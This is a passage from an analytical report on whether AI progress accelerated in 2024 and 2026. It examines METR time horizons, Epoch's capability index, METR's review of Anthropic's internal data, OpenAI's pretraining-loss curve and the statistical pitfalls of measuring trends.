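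Young people are also reporting more of this abuse themselves. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* describes British under-18s who sought help with sexual images of themselves and said the images were fake or manipulated. Together with the rise in OpenAI's reports, this makes a real increase in AI-related abuse likely. But it doesn't establish an acceleration, because the IWF's two totals give only one growth rate, about 1.4 a year, and OpenAI's growth slowed.

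Even reporting streams with different biases can move together for the same misleading reason. According to Booth, an update to xAI's chatbot Grok in late December 2025 let users create sexualized images of real women and children, by one estimate 6,700 an hour. The surge in misuse was real, but the scandal also led several governments to act and gave victims, journalists and hotlines a reason to look harder in early 2026. A rise in all their counts that spring would therefore not independently confirm a lasting change of pace.

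## Capability scores and the speed-up of 2024

Capability scores don't depend on anyone noticing or reporting an event, because evaluators choose the tasks and run the models on them. Their weaknesses are that the unit comes partly from a statistical model and that AI models eventually solve most of the tasks. The two most widely used series, METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's ECI, both seem to have started rising faster in 2024.

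### How the two series are built

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They first timed skilled people on a range of tasks. Co-author David Rein gave examples in the podcast interview AXRP's *47* (2026). Picking the file most likely to contain a password takes seconds, writing a short script to process a data file takes minutes, and repairing a neural network with scrambled internal data takes about eight hours. If several people complete a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times, which limits the influence of one very slow person.

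Each AI model then attempts each task several times. In a March 2026 note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) gives the probability of success as

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. At t = h, the probability is 50 percent. The suite contains about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks. Each task in a family of *n* gets a weight of 1/√*n*, so large families count for less per task.

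For Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6, so the curve predicts success on 50 percent of attempts at 12-hour tasks, 66 percent at four-hour tasks and 80 percent at tasks of about 70 minutes. METR also publishes this 80 percent horizon, but it comes from the same two-parameter curve. METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the measure's limitations that the 80 percent horizon is not a fully independent estimate.

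The fit can even give a better model a shorter time horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which moved its 50 percent point toward longer tasks. At a doubling time of four months, the difference equals about seven weeks of progress.

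The ECI compares models that took different tests through other models that took both, without using human completion times. Suppose model X scored 73 percent on benchmark A, and model Y scored 50 percent on benchmark B. A third model, Z, scored 50 percent on A and 27 percent on B. If both benchmarks have a steepness α of 1, Z's scores imply that B is one unit harder than A. X's capability is one unit above A's difficulty, and Y's capability equals B's difficulty, so X and Y are equally capable.

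Ho and colleagues estimate all capabilities and difficulties together by minimizing the squared errors in the predicted scores. They leave out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Most models score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, where the S-curve is nearly flat, so the estimated difficulty of these benchmarks is uncertain and probably too high. The published index rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

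### The change in slope

Epoch AI estimated that the ECI's frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months in the original study, which covered 2019 to early 2025, and about every four months in more recent data.

| Series | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 8 points a year | 15 points a year | 1.9 |
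| Logarithm of the time horizon | 1.19 a year (doubling in 7 months) | 2.08 a year (doubling in 4 months) | 1.75 |

Time horizons therefore accelerated even on a logarithmic axis, going from 3.3-fold growth a year to eightfold.

The time-horizon data alone don't show whether the change was sudden. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. These correspond to growth rates of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.9 a year, which looks more like a gradual speed-up than a sudden change in April 2024. But only a few models set a new record each year, so the yearly estimates are noisy.

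The ECI seems to have kept rising at the faster pace. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by autumn 2026. That is a rise of roughly 13 to 15 points a year, far above the old slope of 8 points a year, but with no sign of a further speed-up.

### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

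In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, *y* is the measure, *t* is the time in years, and the other letters are fitted constants.

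| Curve | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant slope |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One or two joined lines | At most one bend, if BIC accepts it |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Slope rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Slope rises at a constant rate |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ | Slope rises, at a rate set by p |
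| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Slope grows exponentially |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at a finite date |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

The first forecasts of withheld readings used data up to January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The researchers chose the six-month error in advance as the main test and also calculated errors for the next observation and for the next 3, 9 and 12 months.

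They also repeated the analysis on four versions of the data: only record-setting models, only the main releases of three large developers, the best score available on each day, and daily values interpolated between records. The last version prevents a company from appearing to progress faster just because it releases models more often. The main conclusions held for all four.

The researchers checked the ranking by leaving out observations, and they counted a curve among the best if it outperformed the original top curve in at least 5 percent of the trials. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

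The ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration relative to a single straight line from 2023 onward. Fitting a separate line to reasoning models performed best across the three measures. That line started above the earlier trend and was two to three times as steep.

A jump and a steeper slope together could explain why the estimated bend in the ECI came five months before o1-preview. Suppose the frontier jumped by three points in September 2024, and its slope rose from 8 to 15 points a year. The later line, extended backward, meets the earlier one in April, five months before the jump. A model made of two joined lines cannot include a jump, so it puts the bend too early. The April date is therefore compatible with reasoning models as the main cause, but within a few months developers also made more use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a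 model for correct results, and let models do more computation per answer.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and can't use outside tools. Developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may explain the steady slope. This evidence is weak, however, because there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

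Epoch AI couldn't determine the new growth rate precisely, because several curves with a rising slope predicted each measure about as well as the reasoning split. The ECI test covered June 2024 to April 2026, fewer than four separate six-month periods, and the overlapping forecasts add little independent evidence. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion after fitting four growth curves that explain METR's results almost equally well but give very different forecasts.

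The acceleration may also be limited to programming and mathematics, which dominate the three measures that sped up. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Results can differ even between these two fields. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI but 164 on the software version, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

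Models may be improving at a different rate on other kinds of work, but results rarely go back far enough to measure it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. This is evidence that the index overstates what models can do in an office, but a single round of tests can't show how fast they are improving.

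### Has growth started to flatten?

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve that had already passed its inflection point, where an ordinary S-curve reaches half its ceiling. If time horizons in hours had passed that point by the time of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was just under five hours, the ceiling would be below about ten hours. If the S-curve applied to the logarithm of the horizon instead, the horizon's growth rate should have been falling.

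The jump to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6 is only weak evidence against the fit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours for that horizon, which doesn't by itself rule out a ceiling of ten hours. Later models make such a low ceiling harder to defend. In June, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. The ECI's rise to 166 points also shows no flattening.

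An inflection point before February 2026 therefore looks unlikely, but a higher ceiling remains possible. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects S-curves because growth has shown no sign of slowing and because small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. This sensitivity to early data makes any forecast of a particular ceiling less reliable, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

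Epoch AI's comparison also can't show whether scores are approaching a ceiling, because none of its eight candidate curves was an S-curve. Five could only bend upward. The reasoning split and the piecewise line could fit a lower slope, but not a gradual levelling off.

### Could both series share an artifact?

Time horizons and the ECI may agree because they share the same flaws. A critic quoted by Transformer makes this objection to METR's comparison of time horizons in different fields. Many of the benchmarks in that comparison also rely on unrealistic tasks and on guesses about how long those tasks take humans. AI companies train their models to do well on all of these benchmarks, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

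Errors in the human task times can't explain the bend in the ECI, which doesn't use them. Training aimed at benchmarks could affect both series. The rise in scores would be real, but part of it might not carry over to other work.

METR checked whether its public tasks had inflated the results, since a model might have seen them in training. Using only private tasks changed most 50 percent horizons by no more than 5 to 10 percent. But Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. Still, a handful of tasks can substantially move the newest point on the chart.

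The human-time axis may also have distorted the speed-up. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, using results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. The relationship is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

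Frontier models were crossing that flat stretch around the time of the reported bend. Ho and colleagues' conversion formula gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 46 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. Some of the rapid growth in 2024 may therefore reflect the axis more than better models. The axis can't explain the growth since then. The time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 six months later, all above the flat stretch. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5.3 hours, the doubling time between those two models was about five months.

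### Robust doubling times, uncertain horizons

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the data to test how much errors in the human times matter. METR treats the average time of successful attempts as exact, even when only one person finished the task, and uses estimates when no one did. The reanalysis carried this uncertainty through to the final results and also considered failed attempts.

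| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Ranges for the horizons widen by 14% |
| Shift all human times by the typical difference between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3, up or down |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Any of the variations tested | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

As with a constant reporting rate, an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged.

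An error that grows with task length changes the slope, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test one such case, in which METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. Suppose the people who attempted ten-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who attempted one-hour tasks. The ten-hour tasks would then take the people who attempted one-hour tasks 20 hours. A measured rise from one to ten hours would really be a rise from one to 20, which is 4.3 doublings instead of 3.3, and an apparent doubling time of four months would really be about three.

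Errors that mainly affect the newest models distort estimates of acceleration more than estimates of the average doubling time. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's fitting procedure inflated recent horizons more than earlier ones, and correcting it lowered some by up to 20 percent. Random errors in task lengths may cause a similar bias, because the longest estimates are often too high. METR's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent with its standard type of curve but hardly changes the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. If the newest horizon should be 36 percent lower and the one from a year earlier is right, the uncorrected data overstate the last year's growth rate by 0.45 natural-log units per year. This has little effect on a slope fitted to several years of models, but it could make a steady trend appear to accelerate at the end.

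### One model above the line

One model beating the forecast isn't enough to show that the trend has become steeper. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but the evidence for a practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

Later models can show what kind of change Mythos Preview represented. If it was a one-off jump, its successors should stay about seven months ahead of the old trend. If the pace doubled when it appeared, the lead should grow by one month every month and reach 13 months after half a year. If the lead disappears, the result was an outlier or specific to that model.

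METR's evaluation of Mythos 5 covered software and research tasks in general, so it doesn't settle this. METR found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, and some information from Anthropic also supported that view. But the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, so they could have missed a larger advance.

Several models above the line are better evidence than one. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* reports that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached their time horizons one to three months earlier than a seven-month doubling time predicted. All four would land above the line one time in 16 if each had an independent 50 percent chance of doing so, but their errors aren't independent because the models were tested on many of the same tasks.

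The steady lead over the old trend line also suggests a jump more than a new slope. The four models came out over about seven months in 2025. If the doubling time had been four months throughout, their lead should have grown by about five months, but it stayed between one and three months. However, a factor-of-two error in a single horizon would shift that model's lead by seven months, so these four models can't establish either pattern.

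### When the tasks run out

METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it gave little information about models that could do most of its tasks. When METR (2026) released version 1.1 in January, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human completion times. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. From then on, a further speed-up in time horizons could have gone unnoticed.

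METR updated the measure on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks, with estimates of how long they take humans, and more open-ended ones. METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

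The longer tasks restore some ability to tell the best models apart, but a growth rate calculated across the update could mix two different measures. If the new tasks give a model a horizon 30 percent longer than the old ones would have, a comparison with a result from a year earlier will overstate the growth rate by 0.26. Analysts could correct for this by running the same older models on both sets of tasks. In the January revision, METR re-estimated 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available or needed substantial changes to the software used to run them.

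The open-ended tasks also require judgment, which is harder to score. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were nevertheless rated "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings show improvement, but the distance between them isn't fixed, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate, let alone an acceleration. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

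## Company data and the speed-up reported in 2026

Public scores show a company's progress only when it releases a model, so they miss unreleased models that its staff already use. The companies have fuller records. In late 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of its records, and OpenAI and Anthropic each published a curve showing how well their models predict text. The data strengthened the case that progress had sped up again, but also led to a dispute about what had sped up and why.

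### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), from August 12 to October 29 Anthropic provided METR with benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers, though it could turn down individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

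METR also learned when models became available to most of Anthropic's employees. These dates are useful because release dates distort the slope when the wait before release changes, though a constant wait has no effect. If the wait grows from one month to three over a year, 12 months of progress inside the company take 14 months to appear in public, and the slope measured from release dates is a seventh too low.

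The main series is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. In METR's main analysis, the AECI rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Brinsa also reports how far that figure could move:

| Basis | Later pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main fit | 1.9 |
| Allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
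| Judgment of most of the METR team | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The third row matters most because the assumption about difficulty sets the spacing between models. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so an analyst can't tell from the scores which is right. At 1.1, there is hardly any acceleration. A sharp bend would show up on any scale, but when scores are noisy, an analyst has to average over months on each side of it.

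The team's judgment of "about 2" therefore rests partly on other evidence. It compares the pace in October 2026 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and only on well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's caveat that messier work, which is harder to grade, may not have sped up as much.

The baseline is another weak point, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025. According to a forum user's reading of METR's chart, discussed below, the later slope is about 29 points a year. With a ratio of 1.9, that implies an earlier slope of about 15. If Anthropic's normal pace was 18, the ratio falls to 1.6 with the same recent data.

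### A jump and a smaller bend

Much of the rise came with Claude Mythos Preview, a model in a new and apparently larger tier than Anthropic's Opus models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model's scores, raises the possibility that Anthropic had used more computing power than its trend implied. If so, the jump might be temporary, and later models might fall back to a slower pace as computing power returned to trend.

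METR's unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone, because newer ones kept up the faster pace, but they don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with other trend lines. One version follows the largest type of model at each date, first Opus and then Mythos, and includes a jump when Mythos arrived. The slope after the jump is 1.63 times the slope before it. If the new slope starts ten weeks after the first version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for that model to affect research, the ratio is 1.69.

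A made-up example shows how close the two accounts are. Suppose an index had been rising by 15 points a year and then gained 29 points in 12 months. It could have risen steadily at 29 points a year. It could also have continued at 15 points a year for six months, jumped by about 9 points, and then risen for six months at 24 points a year, which is 1.63 times the old pace. Both paths end at the same level, and over the next year they differ by less than 5 points.

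The choice of models also affects the slope. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the slope for the remaining, smaller models was 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The smaller models can't keep gaining on the larger ones forever, so at least one of these slopes must eventually change. The smaller models may be improving faster because Anthropic trained them on the larger models' outputs, in which case their steeper slope would reflect catching up rather than faster invention.

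Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less independent evidence than two separate models would. dprkay concludes that METR is right about the current pace, but that the ratio was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026. That would make the acceleration more recent and possibly still under way. This seems at least as plausible as a single bend in October 2025, though the errors in the scores are large enough that either could be true.

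### How much of it was due to AI

Brinsa reports that METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase in Anthropic's pace of model improvement to AI by October 2026, though it thought other factors had probably been important in late 2025. METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up simply by expanding its training compute faster. The 80 percent is a share of the increase in pace, not of the whole pace. If the pace doubled, Anthropic would still have been improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. If the pace rose to only 1.3 times the old one, AI added about a quarter of the old pace.

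The 80 percent is a subjective estimate. One researcher told METR in the interviews that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it is consistent with a doubling of the overall pace. If half the time needed to improve a model goes into steps that AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for training runs, doing the other half 12 times faster makes the whole process 1.85 times faster.

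Readers can check little of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers speed up. METR could publish its broad conclusions and a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can refit the public chart, as dprkay did, but they can't evaluate the internal training metrics. dprkay also notes that the assessment quotes an Anthropic researcher who favors an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

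In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The uncertainty is large enough that "not yet twice" and "about twice" describe the same evidence, though they give readers different impressions.

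### The frontier as a maximum

Anthropic's progress accelerated more than a year after the industry-wide acceleration of 2024. These two accelerations don't show that AI progress as a whole sped up twice, because the industry's frontier can accelerate while every company keeps a steady pace, and a speed-up at one company may not change the frontier's pace.

The frontier is the highest of several companies' lines. Suppose company A starts at 100 points and gains 8 a year, while company B starts at 90 and gains 13 a year.

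| Year | Company A | Company B | Frontier | Gain in frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 108 | 103 | 108 | 8 |
| 2 | 116 | 116 | 116 | 8 |
| 3 | 124 | 129 | 129 | 13 |
| 4 | 132 | 142 | 142 | 13 |

The slope of the frontier rises by more than 60 percent after year 2, although both companies progress at a constant pace. The same happens with any number of companies improving at constant rates. A company can overtake the leader only if it is improving faster, so each change of leader makes the frontier steeper. The average of the two companies' scores, by contrast, rises by 10.5 points every year.

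Random errors add to the effect when companies enter the field. Among equally good models, the highest score is above the average by about 0.56 standard deviations if there are two models and by 1.54 if there are ten. The measured frontier therefore rises as more companies compete, even if none of them improves.

In November 2026, nostalgebraist split the ECI by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong. The 2024 bend came from OpenAI, whose slope roughly doubled and whose models then led the industry for a while. Anthropic's slope also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. This later change is visible in the public ECI, without the AECI or any unreleased models.

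On this reading, OpenAI itself sped up in 2024, so that year's bend was not an effect of taking the maximum. It would be a mistake to attribute the bend to the whole industry and then count Anthropic's later bend as a second doubling. If OpenAI's slope went from 7 to 14 points a year and Anthropic's from 9 to 18, the frontier would steepen only from 14 to 18 when Anthropic took the lead. If Anthropic was 4 points behind when it sped up, it would need a year to catch up, and the frontier's slope would stay at 14 until then.

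The public ECI frontier fits this pattern so far. It rose by roughly 13 to 15 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, about the same pace as after the 2024 bend. If the industry's pace had doubled twice since early 2024, the frontier would have risen by about 30 points a year. There is less evidence for each company's own bend, because dividing the models by company leaves few data points per line, and nostalgebraist acknowledges that the data are sparse and noisy.

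If reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning explain OpenAI's bend in 2024, the same change may have reached Anthropic a year later. The new slope would then be a lasting but one-time gain, not the start of a process in which AI keeps speeding up its own development. Anthropic had offered a model with a reasoning mode since early 2025, so this explanation requires its large-scale reinforcement learning to have come later. The explanation is compatible with METR's view that factors other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. The two accounts disagree about 2026, for which METR relied on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

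OpenAI should be a useful comparison because its researchers also use AI heavily. dprkay cites an OpenAI chart showing that a researcher at the 90th percentile used about $7,500 worth of AI output a day by mid-August, twice the early July figure. If such help doubles the pace of research, OpenAI's progress should also have sped up in 2026. Its capability scores show no clear second speed-up, but its pretraining loss does.

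### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the loss, which measures how well the model predicts. The tester gives the model the beginning of a text and looks up the probability it assigned to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11, so a lower loss is better.

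On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two joined lines to the data, which cover 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token therefore rose by about 2 percent a year until February 2026 and by about 17 percent a year afterward.

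Cotra and colleagues note that standard scaling laws predict a slowdown. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the previous one. For the loss to fall faster, compute must therefore grow faster than before or training methods must improve.

The later slope is estimated from few models. At least five of those on OpenAI's chart (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2) came out before the break, so at most about eight came after it, all within about nine months. If there are six, evenly spaced, with a random scatter of *s* around the line, the standard error of the change in slope is about 1.6*s* a year. The measured change is 0.134 a year, and it has to reach about three standard errors because the date of the break was found by searching the data. The change is therefore hard to put down to chance if *s* is below about 0.028, a quarter of the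 whole fall after February. However, successive models that share a pretraining run would provide less evidence than six independent ones.

The ratio of seven is less certain than the break because its denominator is very small. If the early slope were 0.039 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be four, and if it were 0.016, the ratio would be ten. METR now gives the same range, four to ten, for different ways of fitting the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The difference between the early and later slopes, 0.134 a year, would be a steadier figure to quote.

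The size of the speed-up depends heavily on which model is the baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and has improved again since GPT-5.3. But GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, already scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. An analyst who plots the best loss so far would therefore measure the recent improvement from GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5.2. The fall in loss to GPT-6.2 is then smaller and takes 21 months instead of 11, so the slope is at most about half as steep.

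Part of the early flatness may also come from how loss is measured. Models from GPT-4o onward split text into tokens differently from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokens are 5 percent longer on average, each is harder to predict, so an equally good model has a loss per token about 5 percent higher. At a loss of 0.6, that adds 0.03, which is more than a year's improvement at the early rate. This would make the early slope too flat and exaggerate the ratio, but it couldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

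The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the whole curve's shape could be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI itself calls the test sample small. The sample is also all code. A developer who puts more code into the training data will lower the loss on code, possibly at the expense of other subjects. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one thing developers adjust. A second curve measured on ordinary prose would show whether the break extends beyond programming.

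### A backlog of research

Even if the loss really did fall faster, research may not have sped up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that two years of delayed progress arrived at once. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming to fruition together. On gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the ideas it had accumulated and used computing power that it had been unable to exploit. About five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for another large training run, which outsiders estimate takes three or four months.

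gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out. The numbers make it believable. From February 2024 to November 2026, METR's two lines imply a total fall of about 0.16, of which 0.12 came after the break. Spread evenly over the whole period, that is 0.06 a year. A company that had improved steadily at this pace would have ended up with the same loss, and its chart would have shown no break at all.

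If the backlog explanation is right, the slope will return to about 0.06 a year once OpenAI has used up the delayed ideas and spare compute. A loss still falling at 0.156 a year in late 2027 would rule the explanation out. OpenAI's chart already includes an internal model, left out of METR's fit, with a lower loss than GPT-6.2. This shows that the improvement hadn't stopped, but one more model is not enough to tell whether the explanation is right.

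Raschka would like to see a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate the two parts of the backlog. If the new models lie on the old line of loss against compute, OpenAI just trained them with more computing power. If they lie below it, the methods improved. But the chart couldn't show whether people or AI systems found the improvements, or whether people found them in 2024 and only applied them in 2026.

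AI may have contributed to the break without causing most of it. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects that AI could bring a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that he doesn't regard the 2026 improvement as that burst.

Anthropic's loss curve gives the backlog explanation some support. Kaplan (2026) published the curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, which is what one would expect if OpenAI had a backlog and Anthropic didn't. Any smaller speed-up common to both companies would still need another explanation, which could include help from AI. The companies measured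 their losses on different texts, so the shapes of the curves are comparable but the slopes in points per year are not.

### Why the indices didn't bend with the loss

If base models improved much faster from early 2026, benchmark scores should arguably have risen faster too. But neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, shows a break at the same time as OpenAI's loss. Techkoll describes a METR research note of December 5, by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, that offers a possible explanation. METR treats such notes as unfinished work and reviews them less than its reports.

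Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while working on a problem. Improving at this can raise benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have varied over time in how much of their progress came from lower loss and how much from better use of output tokens. Both indices allow models to use output tokens flexibly.

GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest example of a capability gain that pretraining loss didn't reflect. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that their pretraining losses were about the same but their capability scores were 127 and 149. At the frontier's pace of 15 points a year since 2024, that gap equals almost a year and a half of progress. Kaplan explains that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. A series of pretraining losses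 would therefore have missed most of the speed-up of 2024.

METR's explanation holds only if one source of progress slowed while the other sped up. Suppose the index gained 15 points a year before 2026, with 1 point from pretraining and 14 from better use of output tokens. If pretraining's contribution rose sevenfold, in line with the slope of the loss, it would now be 7 points a year, and the contribution from better use of output tokens would have to fall from 14 to 8 for the total to stay at 15. This could happen if, for example, OpenAI moved researchers and compute from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, but it would be something of a coincidence for the two changes to cancel out.

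They may not have canceled. In the same example, if output token use kept contributing 14 points, the index would rise by 21 points a year. After nine months it would be only 4.5 points above the old trend. That is less than the 6-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores on the mathematics and software versions of the ECI, so a break of this size could easily go unnoticed in the first year.

Evaluators could test METR's explanation by giving old and new models the same small limit on output tokens. Under such a limit, models can gain little from longer reasoning, so their scores should depend more on pretraining. If the explanation is right, these scores should have risen slowly until the end of 2025 and faster in 2026, while scores without the limit rose steadily throughout.

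## Adoption and revenue curves

Adoption normally speeds up in its early years, so an acceleration on a linear scale is to be expected.

### The logistic curve

A new technology tends to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of people who might still take it up. The standard model is the *logistic curve*,

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where y is the share of people or firms that use the technology at time t, K is the final level, r is the growth rate at the very start and m is the midpoint, the date at which y reaches half of K. The slope is r·y·(1 − y/K), which rises until the midpoint and falls afterward. The growth rate is r(1 − y/K), which falls from the first day.

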